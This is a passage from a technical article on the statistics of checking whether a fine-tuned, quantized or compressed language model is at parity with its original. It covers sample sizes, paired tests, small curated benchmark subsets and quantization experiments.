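Careless measurement can also help a model pass. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* warns about studies that lack "assay sensitivity", the ability to detect a real difference. Suppose a faulty answer-extraction filter throws away half of each version's correct answers at random. A true drop of 4 points would then appear as a drop of 2. Such a filter makes an improvement harder to show, but in a non-inferiority test it can hide the damage, and running more items won't fix it.

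### How many items the two tests need

The rule for passing determines how many items the team needs. The copy passes a non-inferiority test if the observed net change minus 1.645 standard errors is above the negative of the margin. If the fine-tuning made no difference on average, the observed change will vary around zero and will be above −0.842 standard errors 80% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, the team therefore needs a margin of at least 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors.

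With no true difference, the standard error is the square root of *p*/*n*, where *p* is the flip rate and *n* is the number of items. Solving for *n* with margin *m* gives

non-inferiority: *n* = *p* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / *m*)²

An equivalence test can fail in two ways, because the observed change may stray too far down or too far up. To keep the total chance of failure at 20%, the team can allow only 10% on each side. The observed change stays within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80% of the time, so that number replaces 0.842:

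equivalence: *n* = *p* × ((1.645 + 1.282) / *m*)²

At the customer-support team's flip rate of 13%, the two formulas give the following counts, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Margin | Items for non-inferiority | Items for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8,040 | 11,130 |
| 2 points | 2,010 | 2,780 |
| 5 points | 320 | 450 |
| 10 points | 80 | 110 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. For a 2-point margin, the team ran about a twentieth of the items it needed, which is close to the shortfall in the trial that Altman and Bland criticised. The team could not have shown equivalence with so few items. At this flip rate, with fewer than about 880 items, the 90% interval would extend past the margin on both sides even if the two scores tied exactly, so the copy would fail the test.

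Singh published tables for 11 benchmarks of the number of items needed to certify that a compressed model is equivalent to its original. The formula behind them is labeled "TOST with 80% power" and assumes a true difference of zero, but it uses 0.842, the normal quantile for 80% power in a single one-sided test. The counts are therefore right for a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test (TOST) with the same counts has only about 60% power, because it requires passing two one-sided tests and each fails 20% of the time.

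Standard references on equivalence testing confirm this. Lakens's sample-size formula for a true effect of zero splits the allowed failure rate between the two sides. In a case Lakens tabulates, with two separate groups, a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, a 5% error rate and 80% power, the formula and an exact calculation both give 1,713 observations per group. Leaving the failure rate unsplit, which means using 0.842 instead of 1.282, would give 1,237. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, likewise splits the failure rate only when the true difference is zero.

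*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, a review for medical researchers, gives an equivalence formula with the same shortcut as Singh's. Multiplying Singh's counts by 1.385 corrects them for an equivalence test, which raises the typical figure for MMLU at a 2-point margin from 2,164 to about 3,000. A developer who only wants to rule out a drop can use the published counts unchanged.

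With the correct constant, certifying equivalence within a margin takes slightly more items (about 9%) than detecting a difference of that size with an ordinary two-sided test, as Lakens notes. Singh mistakenly states the reverse in a side remark.

All these counts assume that the true change is zero, which is optimistic for planning. If fine-tuning actually lowers the score by 1 point and the margin is 2 points, the true change is only 1 point from the margin, and the team needs about 8,000 items instead of 2,010. An equivalence test then needs about as many items as a non-inferiority test, because the observed change is very unlikely to exceed the upper limit, which is 3 points above the true change. As the true drop approaches the margin, the number of items needed grows without bound. A true gain reduces the number needed for a non-inferiority test, to about 900 if the fine-tuned copy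 is 1 point better.

### Very few flips, or none

Light fine-tuning may leave every answer on a small subset unchanged. Suppose both versions of a model get the same 72 of 100 questions right. The flip rate in the sample is zero, so the paired formula gives a standard error of zero and a confidence interval from zero to zero. Taken literally, this interval means that the two versions are equally accurate on all possible questions, which a sample of 100 can't prove.

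A better method is to calculate the highest flip rate that is still plausible when a sample contains no flips. If 3% of all items flip, the probability of drawing 100 at random and seeing no flips is 0.97^100, or just under 5%, so 3% is about the upper limit at 95% confidence. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit on an event's rate at about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials with no events. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule to doctors who might conclude that a drug is safe because nobody in the trial had a bad reaction, but only for samples of more than 30.

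A perfect match on 100 items is compatible with flips on up to 3% of MMLU, or about 420 questions. In the worst case all of those flips are losses, and the score drops by 3 points. A perfect match therefore doesn't establish non-inferiority at a 2-point margin, though it comes much closer than seven losses and six gains did. With no losses on 150 random items, the team could rule out a drop of more than 2 points, whether or not there were gains, because a model's score can't drop by more than the share of items it loses. A small random subset can support a fairly tight claim only when the change causes very few losses. Even with a true loss rate of 0.5%, the team would see at least one loss in 150 items more than half the time.

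The formula fails at zero flips because of a wider problem with the usual intervals. They rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few results or when nearly all of them are the same. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small benchmarks with known true accuracies, using 3, 10, 30 or 100 items. At 100 items, the usual 95% intervals for a single model's accuracy contained the true value 92.5% of the time. With fewer items they contained it less often, and they had zero width whenever a model got every item right or every item wrong. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that corrects for this, or a simple Bayesian interval.

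A shortfall of 2.5 percentage points in coverage is tolerable, and it matters much less to the customer-support team than the width of the interval. But the approximation may be less accurate for a paired comparison than the number of items suggests, because only the 13 flips carry information about the direction of the change. An interval designed for paired proportions would be better than the simple formula when there are a dozen or fewer flips.

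The exact version of McNemar's test avoids the bell curve, but because counts of losses are whole numbers, its false alarm rate falls below the intended 5%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated error rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size and success rates. The exact test's false alarm rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs. They prefer the "mid-*p*" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and whose false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their calculations. In one cancer study they reanalysed, 16 patients had changed in one direction and 6 in the other. The exact test gave a *p*-value of 0.053 and the mid-*p* version gave 0.035.

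For the customer-support team, switching to mid-*p* lowers the one-sided *p*-value from 0.5 to about 0.4, which is still far from significant. The choice of test matters in closer cases. Kübler and colleagues chose the exact test because they want a firm guarantee against false alarms, which is a sound reason. But a team that takes a non-significant result as evidence of no degradation should be wary of the exact test, because a test that rarely raises false alarms also misses more real degradation.

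### A fixed benchmark and related questions

The calculations so far treat the 100 items as a sample from an unlimited supply of questions, which Miller calls a "super-population". This suits a claim about general knowledge. The calculations overstate the uncertainty if the claim is only about the full MMLU score, because the team has already tested some of the finite set of questions that determine that score.

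The finite-population correction multiplies the standard error by the square root of (1 − *n*/*N*), where *N* is the number of items in the full benchmark. For 100 of MMLU's 14,042 items, the multiplier is 0.996, so the standard error stays at 3.6 points. The multiplier is 0.92 for 200 of GSM8K's 1,319 items, 0.62 for 100 of HumanEval's 164, and zero for any full benchmark.

The correction can affect whether a benchmark has enough items to support a claim. Suppose a change flips 13% of the answers on GSM8K and the margin is 2 points. A claim about school mathematics in general would need about 2,010 items, more than the 1,319 in all of GSM8K. A claim about the GSM8K score itself would need only about 800. A developer can legitimately use the smaller number, provided that the claim in the release note is about GSM8K and not about mathematical ability.

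Another assumption is that the items are independent. Reading benchmarks often ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller compared the usual standard errors with ones that allow for such clusters, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

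Designers of medical trials account for the same effect by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. Suppose the customer-support team had used 20 passages with five questions each, and ρ was 0.3. The variance would grow by a factor of 2.2, and the standard error would rise from 3.6 to 5.3 points. The 100 questions would then give about as much precision as 45 independent ones.

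For a parity claim, correlation between changes in score matters, rather than correlation between the scores themselves. If a model gets every question on a hard passage wrong both before and after fine-tuning, those questions contribute zeros and do not harm the comparison. Correlation is a problem when the fine-tuned copy gets several questions on the same passage wrong that the original got right. Miller gives a clustered formula for paired differences, but the published ratios are for single scores, so they may overstate or understate the correction a parity check needs.

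The effect of clustering also depends on how the team draws the subset. A hundred questions drawn at random from DROP would come from around 90 different passages, so clustering would barely matter. A hundred questions from ten complete passages would be far less informative. With so few clusters, the intervals may be hard to correct. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples, even clustered intervals contained the true value less often than they should.

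Repeated runs can also make a sample seem larger than it is. Krishnamachari describes a researcher who simulates a million data packets in one run and reports a million observations, when the experiment has produced one observation, measured a million times. Likewise, asking the same 100 questions ten times doesn't give the team 1,000 items. It is worth averaging the ten answers to each question because this removes much of the run-to-run noise, but it doesn't reduce the error from having drawn those 100 questions.

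### Subsets that nobody drew at random

Everything above depends on the items having been picked at random. A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary if the team repeatedly drew new samples. Stratified random samples also have a standard error, with a slightly different formula. The 100 anchor items in tinyMMLU don't have one in this sense, because the published list is fixed and every team that uses it runs the same questions.

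The team can still apply the paired formula to the flips on those 100 items, but the result has no clear meaning. One problem is that the anchors have different weights. A flip on an anchor that represents 3% of the benchmark moves the score by 3 points, while a flip on another anchor may move it by half a point. A weighted formula could handle that. The more serious problem is that the designers chose the anchors for their pattern of answers, so the anchors may flip more or less often than the items they represent. For a given original and copy, the subset's error is a single fixed amount, which the team doesn't know and can't estimate from the variation among the anchors.

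Treating the anchors as a random sample contradicts what is known about their origin, because tinyBenchmarks selected them by looking at how a set of source models had answered the questions. Miller's super-population is also a fiction to some extent. Nobody drew MMLU at random from all possible questions, so confidence intervals for general knowledge rest on an assumption that nobody can check. But MMLU didn't select its questions using source models' answers, so the assumption is not contradicted in the same way. Instead of using anchors, a team can easily draw 100 of the 14,042 questions at random and get a valid standard error.

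The error of a curated subset can also be estimated across models rather than across items, as with the published average error of about 2 points for tinyMMLU. An error measured this way on pairs of original and altered models would be a reasonable guide for a new pair that resembled the tested ones, but whether a new fine-tune resembles them is a matter of judgement. Polo and colleagues themselves warn that choosing items by which ones earlier models got right or wrong can be unreliable when the patterns are spurious, giving the example of a model specialised to one domain.

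Predictions from item response theory can add a bias that shrinks only slowly as the sample grows. Suppose the fine-tuning did damage that the fitted abilities can't capture, and the copy's predicted chances of a correct answer are 1.5 points too high on average over the items the team didn't run. If the predictions for the original are accurate, the p-IRT estimate will understate the drop. The table compares this bias with the standard error of a plain random sample, for a 13% flip rate on MMLU and before any finite-population correction.

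| Items run | Standard error of a random sample | Bias of the p-IRT estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 points | 1.49 points |
| 400 | 1.8 points | 1.46 points |
| 1,600 | 0.9 points | 1.33 points |

The random error halves each time the team quadruples the number of items. The bias falls only because the team replaces some predictions with real answers, and at 1,600 items it has replaced about a ninth of the predictions. With 100 items, a bias of 1.5 points may be acceptable in exchange for an estimate that varies less. But the confidence interval reflects only the random error, so as the team runs more items, the interval narrows around the wrong value.

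Blending in the weighted anchor score, as gp-IRT does, only partly guards against this, because the blend relies on a typical prediction error estimated from source models. If that estimate is 2 points, the anchor score gets 43% of the weight with 100 items. If the predictions for an unusual fine-tune are actually off by 6 points, the anchor score should get about 87% of the weight, but the formula still gives it 43%, so 3.4 points of the prediction error remain in the final estimate. With 500 items, about 1.3 points would remain. Subtracting the original model's estimated score cancels any part of that error that also affects the original model, but not the part that fine-tuning introduced, which belongs to the change the team wants to measure.

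## Tests of small subsets on models that had already been scored

A curated subset has no ordinary standard error, so researchers have to measure its typical error on models whose full results they already have. This takes little computation because public leaderboards release each model's answer to every item. As in the original tests of tinyBenchmarks, researchers divide the models into source models, whose full results the method can use, and target models. They hide the target models' answers except those on the chosen items, use the method to estimate each target model's full-benchmark result, and compare the estimate with the true result. They repeat this with other random divisions so that their findings don't depend on one lucky split.

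These tests don't require running any models, and a random subset of the same size is a natural baseline. But the results depend a lot on how researchers divide the models and on whether they estimate one model's score or pick the better of two.

### Estimating one score from 50 items

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with at least 84 models. Every method used a target model's answers to only 50 items. In the first experiment, the source models were a random three-quarters of each benchmark's models. The plain average of a random sample missed the true score by 4.8 points on average. gp-IRT, the blended estimate from tinyBenchmarks, reduced the error by about 30%, to 3.3 points.

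A much simpler method did better. It draws 50 items at random and uses the source models' results to fit a regression that predicts a new model's full score from its answers to those items. This reduced the error by 37%, to 2.9 points. Trying 10,000 random subsets and keeping the most predictive one reduced it only slightly more, to 2.7. So most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction step, and the choice of items matters much less than was assumed when curated subsets were designed. The weighted version of Anchor Points, which has no prediction step, did slightly worse than the plain average.

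In the second experiment, the source models were the weakest half of the collection and the targets were the strongest 30%. This is closer to what a developer faces when testing a new model. The table gives the average errors for both experiments in percentage points. Its last row shows augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), an existing statistical method that Zhang and colleagues adapted to benchmarks.

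| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points, weighted | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression's error more than quadrupled, and quadrupling the number of items barely reduced it. The regression appears to be biased toward the range of full scores it learned from weak models. gp-IRT did far better. It was about as accurate as the plain average with 50 items, but less accurate with 200.

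Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each target model agreed with the source models beyond chance. For nearly every method except the plain average, errors were larger when agreement was lower. A lightly fine-tuned copy of a familiar model probably resembles the source models closely enough for a good estimate, but a copy that unlearning or compression has damaged in an unusual way resembles them less. The estimate is therefore likely to be poorest for the kind of damage a developer would most want to catch.

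These methods can sometimes work on unfamiliar models. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) held out whole model families and fitted a simple IRT model to random subsets. The IRT model matched or beat the plain average on legal, medical and mathematical tests, but did much worse on WMT-14, a translation test. A team relying on IRT would need to know beforehand whether its own benchmark was more like WMT-14 or the other tests.

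A low average error can also be misleading. *Learning More from Less* (2026) points out that a method can lower its average error by pulling every estimate towards the mean of all models. As a check, the paper measured how often each method correctly predicted whether a model would get an individual item right. On SEED-Bench-2-Plus, an image-understanding benchmark, gp-IRT was correct 59% of the time with 10 items and 75% with 50. Pulling estimates towards the mean is a particular problem for a parity check because it also shrinks the differences between models. If a method moves every score halfway to the mean, a true drop of 4 points appears as a drop of 2.

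The simplest way to reduce the error is to run more items. Zhang and colleagues write that a random sample with twice as many items beats every other method, even for similar models. Their average errors for similar models don't quite support this, since random sampling was off by 3.3 points with 100 items and the regression by 2.9 with 50. The claim does hold for stronger models, where random sampling was off by 3.1 points with 100 items and the best method with 50 items was off by 4.0.

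### Why AIPW held up

AIPW starts from the plain average of a random sample and corrects it for an unlucky draw. For each target model, it uses the sampled items to fit a regression that predicts the target's answer to an item from the source models' answers to the same item. It then makes predictions for the whole benchmark and checks whether the sampled items look easier or harder than the rest. With *n* items run out of *N*, the formula is

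AIPW estimate = score on the sample + (1 − *n*/*N*) × (average prediction on the items not run − average prediction on the sample)

Suppose a model gets 72 of 100 random MMLU items right. The predictions average 74% on these 100 items but 71% on the 13,942 items not run. The sample therefore looks 3 points easier than the rest, and the estimate is about 72 + (71 − 74) = 69%.

AIPW uses the predictions only as a difference, so overestimating every item by the same amount doesn't change its score. In p-IRT, almost all of that error passes into the score. If the predictions don't separate easy items from hard ones, AIPW's correction is near zero and the result is close to the plain average. AIPW's error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, however bad the predictions are.

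Good predictions still make the estimate more precise. When the sample is a small part of the benchmark, a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and actual answers removes up to a quarter of the variance, which reduces the typical error by about 13%. With 50 items, AIPW reduced the error by 30% for similar models and 13% for stronger ones. In the harder experiment, it was more accurate than the plain average on 18 of 19 benchmarks. With 200 items, it reduced the error for stronger models by only 2%.

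The ordinary paired comparison is a special case of AIPW. Suppose a team has already run the original model on all of MMLU, uses its answers as predictions for the fine-tuned copy, and tests the copy on 100 random items. The correction is then the original's full score minus its score on the sample, and adding it to the copy's sample score gives the AIPW estimate of the copy's full score. Subtracting the original's full score from that estimate leaves the copy's sample score minus the original's, which is the same net change that a paired comparison on those 100 items would give. An original usually predicts its own copy better than other models do, so a paired check on random items probably already provides most of the benefit AIPW could offer.

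### Picking the better of two models

A claim of no degradation compares two models, so a test on pairs of models is more relevant than a test on single scores. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how often a subset ranks two models in the same order as the full benchmark. They grouped pairs of models by the gap between their full-benchmark scores, in half-point steps. They defined the minimum detectable accuracy difference as the smallest gap at which the subset ranked the better model higher at least 80% of the time. If that difference is 5 points, the subset can't reliably rank two models that are 3 points apart.

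The researchers used leaderboard records for four benchmarks and randomly divided the models 50 times, each time into 300 source models and 50 target models. The models scored between 27% and 76% on MMLU. The data for tinyBenchmarks came from the same leaderboard, so a team that applies the published tinyMMLU weights to a model scoring 90% is using them outside the range of scores they were derived from.

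The table gives the minimum detectable accuracy difference, in percentage points, for three small sizes.

| Items run | Benchmark | Random sample | tinyBenchmarks | Anchor Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | MMLU | 20 | 12.5 | 3 |
| 50 | MMLU-Pro | 6.6 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 100 | MMLU-Pro | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Anchor Points works well with 10 items, at least for separating models of clearly different quality. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the models had to be 6 points apart for Anchor Points to separate them with 10 items, compared with 16 points for tinyBenchmarks. The gap required for tinyBenchmarks fell to 4 points with 100 items and 1 point with 1,000.

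The advantage of careful selection disappears at around 250 items. At that size, random samples were competitive on the three larger benchmarks, and every method could order models about 2 points apart. With 500 MMLU items, tinyBenchmarks and random sampling could both order models 2 points apart. With 1,000 items, Anchor Points was the worst method. Yauney and colleagues suspect that its clusters become too uneven. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the clusters contained a single item, while the largest tenth of clusters held half of the benchmark, so a few anchors had to represent many questions. Adding source models helped much less than adding even a few items.

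With 100 MMLU-Pro items, Anchor Points estimated individual scores less accurately than random sampling but ranked pairs of models more accurately. Some of its errors must therefore have affected both models in a pair alike and cancelled when one score was subtracted from the other. This is encouraging for curated subsets, although it gives little information about how large an error remains for any particular pair.

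To test whether the subsets measured wider ability, the researchers chose them from one half of each benchmark and checked the conclusions drawn from them against the other half. On the three larger benchmarks, the minimum detectable difference rose by no more than about half a point, so the subsets reflected more than the quirks of the questions they were chosen from.

Small subsets are less reliable for ordering models whose scores are close together. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro, and 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. With 25 items, no method could reliably order models less than 5 points apart, so about half of the comparisons were unreliable. Even with 1,000 items, most methods could reliably order only models at least 2 points apart, and 21% of the pairs were closer than that.

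In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), scores on 200 random items had a correlation of 0.959 with full-benchmark scores, and random sampling beat several selection methods. But when models vary widely in quality, the correlation is largely determined by the easy comparisons, so it can be high even if the subset ranks the closest pairs of models little better than chance.

Eighty percent agreement is also a lenient standard. By the usual bell-curve approximation, the better model scores higher on a random subset 80% of the time when the true gap is only 0.84 standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs a gap about three times as large, 2.49 standard errors, for 80% power. At the minimum detectable difference, such a test would show a significant drop only about one time in five. A hundred random MMLU-Pro items can correctly order typical leaderboard models 4.4 points apart about 80%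 of the time, but a significance test would need a gap of around 13 points to detect it with 80% power.

### Pairs that a full benchmark can't separate

Running every item doesn't always settle which model is better at the kind of task a benchmark represents. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) treats a benchmark's items as a sample of possible questions and asks whether there are enough of them to detect a gap of the size observed, with a 5% error rate and 80% power. If there are too few, the comparison counts as unresolved. The analysis covered 40 comparisons between five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Eleven were unresolved, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less. All 23 comparisons with a gap of more than 5 points were resolved.

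A difference between two models can be statistically significant even when the benchmark has too few items to detect a difference of that size reliably. On HellaSwag's 10,042 items, two of the models differed by 0.46 points. One version of McNemar's test gave a *p*-value of 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054. The benchmark had only about half the items needed to detect a gap that small with 80% power.

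Kotawala also compared adjacent pairs among the ten highest-ranked models on MMLU-Pro, and four of the nine pairs were unresolved. The count rose to six when the analysis allowed for score differences that cluster by subject. If items were independent, 432 would have been enough to detect the 6.61-point gap between the fourth and fifth models. But because the gap came largely from particular subjects, detecting it would take 13,621 items, more than the whole benchmark contains. Damage from a fine-tune that affects only a few subjects could be hard to detect for the same reason.

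Comparing two models takes far fewer items when their answers agree closely. The second and third models were 1.73 points apart, and the correlation between their right-or-wrong answers was 0.93, so 778 items were enough. The fifth and sixth were a similar 1.88 points apart, but their correlation was only 0.45, and comparing them required 5,786 items even before any allowance for subjects. Among the 40 comparisons in the first analysis, the paired calculation typically required less than half as many items as the unpaired one.

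A benchmark can provide excellent evidence that two models are at parity even when it can't show which is better. The third and fourth models differed by 0.10 points with a correlation of 0.99, which suggests that they are close relatives. Establishing which one is ahead would take about 40,000 items, more than MMLU-Pro has. But the 90% interval on MMLU-Pro extends only about a tenth of a point on either side of the measured gap, which shows that any difference between them is far below any margin a developer is likely to choose.

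Planning errors can make a test weaker than the team intends. Kotawala describes a shortcut that estimates the sample size for a paired comparison by multiplying the unpaired sample size by one minus the correlation between the two models' item scores. The shortcut works if the unpaired sample size allows for the random error in both models' scores. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the unpaired size is 1,471 items per model, and the shortcut gives 1,030, almost exactly the correct 1,028. If the unpaired size allows for the error in only one score, it is 736, and the shortcut gives 515, about half the number needed.

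According to Kotawala, a standard textbook formula and two widely used programs, G\*Power and R's pwr package, give the smaller starting figure, 736. That is surprising because these tools compare two independent groups, and 736 is correct only when one of the two scores is already known exactly. Anyone using the shortcut would benefit from checking which figure their calculator returns. A team that ran 515 items would have about 51% power instead of 80%, so it would miss a real 5-point drop about half the time.

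### Choosing among random subsets

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random is Almost Enough?*, compared random and curated subsets on 70 benchmarks of text, images and agent tasks. They found that random subsets usually give small errors but occasionally give very large ones, mainly because a draw that happens to contain easy items raises every model's score at once, an effect they call a common shift.

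The paper's method, BestRand, is meant to avoid such draws. It takes a random pool of items four times as large as the subset it needs and runs five "probe" models that need little compute on the pool. It then draws 128 candidate subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which the probes' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool. The only extra work is running the probes once.

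On the 44 text benchmarks, subsets containing a tenth of the items had an average error of 3.2 points when chosen at random, 3.3 with tinyBenchmarks, 6.8 with Anchor Points and 2.7 with BestRand. ZipBench, a curated method that two of the BestRand authors had helped develop, had an average error of 3.0 points. Two of ZipBench's own developers therefore found it only slightly more accurate than random sampling, though they were also introducing BestRand as a replacement.

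This comparison puts the curated methods at a disadvantage because they had only five source models to learn from, whereas tinyBenchmarks originally used about 300. With hundreds of source models, the best of the other methods roughly matched BestRand. But when the source and target models differed in strength, family or release date, every method that had learned from past answers did worse than plain random sampling. BestRand still did better than random sampling. Using a fifth of the items, it had an average error of 1.7 points, compared with 1.9 for random subsets and 2.4 for tinyBenchmarks. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results for stronger models.

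BestRand hardly improved rankings. With a fifth of the items on the text benchmarks, its rankings had a correlation of 0.942 with the full-benchmark rankings, against 0.941 for random subsets. One would expect this from a method that reduces the common shift, because a shift that raises every score equally doesn't change the order of the models. Such a shift also disappears when a team subtracts the original's score from the copy's, so BestRand is a sensible way to estimate a score but offers little to a team that wants to estimate a change.

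For plain random subsets, the theory behind BestRand shows that the errors in two models' estimated scores have the same correlation as the models' right-or-wrong answers on the full benchmark. Published average errors don't show this correlation. In the customer-support example, it is estimated at 0.68 from the answers on the 100 items. Each version's score has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so with that correlation the standard error of the net change is 3.6 points, which matches the figure from the flip rate.

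### Unrelated models and altered copies

Most of the pairs in these tests are unrelated models, often from different developers or of different sizes. An altered copy agrees with its original much more often than unrelated models agree with each other, which reduces the noise in a parity check. However, the gap between their scores is usually much smaller and therefore harder to detect.

Suppose two unrelated models are 10 points apart and disagree on 30% of items. On 100 random items, the weaker model would tie or beat the stronger one only about one time in 25, and the 90% interval for the gap would extend about 9 points either way. Suppose instead that a fine-tuned copy of a model gets 3% of items newly wrong and 2% newly right, for a true drop of 1 point. The interval would extend only about 3.7 points either way, but the copy would still tie or beat the original about four times in ten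 because the drop is so small. Agreement rates from leaderboard tests would therefore greatly overstate the chance of noticing damage from fine-tuning, and standard errors from those tests would overstate the uncertainty in the measured change.

These figures apply only to random subsets. For curated subsets, the ten near-identical models that Madaan and colleagues trained are a better guide than most pairs of leaderboard models. On those ten models, tinyBenchmarks had no obvious advantage over a random sample.

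Picking the better model is also a different task from putting an upper limit on the size of a drop. If a copy has lost 5 points and the estimated loss on a subset is 1 point, the two versions are still in the correct order, which counts as a success under the minimum detectable accuracy difference. But a team with a 2-point margin would be badly misled, because the estimate is within the margin and the true loss is not. Conversely, if a subset misorders two versions that differ by a tenth of a point, the error hardly matters to a parity claim.

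Researchers could test whether curated subsets detect differences between a model and an altered copy of it without running any more models, because leaderboard records already include such pairs. Eight of Kotawala's 40 comparisons are between a base model and its own instruction-tuned version.

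## Experiments on compressed models and repeated runs

Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, produces many pairs of original and altered models. Developers usually release language models with 16 bits per number, which allow up to 65,536 different values. Eight bits allow 256 values and four bits allow 16, so quantization rounds each number to one of the few values available. It can apply to the weights (numbers learned in training), the activations (intermediate results calculated while the model runs) or the key-value cache (stored intermediate results for text the model has already processed).

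Quantization is convenient for testing parity claims because researchers know exactly what they changed and can make the change gentler or harsher by choosing the number of bits. They can also compare it with changes that should lose nothing, such as running the same model again or on different hardware, to see how far apart two scores can be when the model is the same.

### Twenty-five thousand items per model

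Kübler and colleagues, who adapted McNemar's paired test to this problem, ran original and compressed versions of several models on six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they used only 20,282 items. They left out MATH, a set of competition problems, because a parsing fault gave even the original model a score near zero.

The table shows some of their results. Net changes and drops are in percentage points. FP8 is an 8-bit number format. The last column gives the largest drop consistent with the data at 95% confidence, calculated from the published counts of gains and losses.

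| Model | Change | Net change | Flip rate | Largest drop not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Same command run again | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.10 |
| Llama 8B | Different graphics processors | +0.14 | 2.7% | 0.03 |
| Llama 8B | Weights in 8 bits | −0.11 | 4.5% | 0.33 |
| Llama 8B | Weights and activations in FP8 | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.26 |
| Llama 8B | Key-value cache and attention in FP8 | −0.79 | 9.0% | 1.10 |
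| Llama 8B | Weights in 4 bits | −1.73 | 12.6% | 2.10 |
| Mistral 24B | Weights in 4 bits | −0.87 | 10.6% | 1.20 |
| Llama 70B | Weights and activations in 8 bits | −0.61 | 4.2% | 0.84 |
| Llama 70B | Key-value cache and attention in FP8 | −0.29 | 4.2% | 0.52 |

Running the unchanged model again flipped 331 items, with 163 losses and 168 gains. All but three of these flips were on MATH, where the model writes out a long solution. None of the 12,032 MMLU-Pro items flipped. Changing the serving software, the number of processors or the type of processor flipped between 2.4% and 2.8% of items, and the tests found no drop in any of these cases.

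The two FP8 versions of the 8B model had almost the same flip rate, but only one was detectably degraded. Storing the weights and activations in FP8 led to 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains. Using FP8 for the key-value cache and the attention calculation led to 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains, and the pooled test gave a *p*-value of about 0.00002.

With the FP8 cache, accuracy fell by 2.0 points on MATH and 0.7 on MMLU-Pro but did not change on GPQA or IFEval. On GPQA, a set of 1,192 difficult science questions, 25 answers went from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, 23 changed in each direction. A team that compared accuracy only on GPQA or IFEval would have missed the degradation.

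For the 70B model, the FP8 cache led to 453 losses and 395 gains. Kübler and colleagues present this 0.3-point drop to demonstrate their method's sensitivity. The evidence is moderate. Pooling all the items gave a *p*-value of 0.025, testing the benchmark with the strongest sign of a drop gave 0.046, and combining the separate *p*-values gave 0.076. The same data rule out a drop of more than about half a point, so a developer with a 1-point margin could accept this version even if the drop is real.

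Kübler and colleagues flag a model when any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5%. By that rule they should also flag the 8B model with 8-bit weights, because it lost 17 items and gained four on GPQA, even though its overall drop was only 0.11 points. With six benchmarks and ten altered versions of the same model, one result like this could easily be chance.

### What 100 of those items would have shown

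On the full suite, the 8B model with FP8 weights and activations can't have lost more than about 0.3 points. If a team had instead tested the same model on 100 items drawn at random from the suite, with the same flip rate and a tied score, the standard error would be 3.0 points, and the team could rule out only drops of more than about 5 points. Only the larger test supports a claim that most users would care about.

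A small test would usually miss a drop as small as the one measured for the FP8 cache. If the cache's true drop is the measured 0.79 points, a one-sided test at the 5% level on 100 random items would flag it about 8% of the time, compared with 5% for a model with no drop. The team would need roughly 9,000 items to flag it 80% of the time. With 100 items, the test would flag even the 1.73-point drop from 4-bit weights only about one time in eight.

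Reliably detecting a true drop of 0.29 points on the 70B model would take about 31,000 items. The researchers ran 20,282, which gave them roughly a 64% chance of detecting it.

A random sample of 100 items is enough to detect a very large drop in score. The 4-bit version of the 70B model fell from 57.2% to 17.7%, which almost any such sample would have revealed. Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in the serving software, because a spot check with other software showed a much smaller drop.

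### Rounding errors and reasoning models

Harmless flips come mostly from rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers depends on the hardware and on how many requests it is handling at once. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word) is most probable when two are almost tied.

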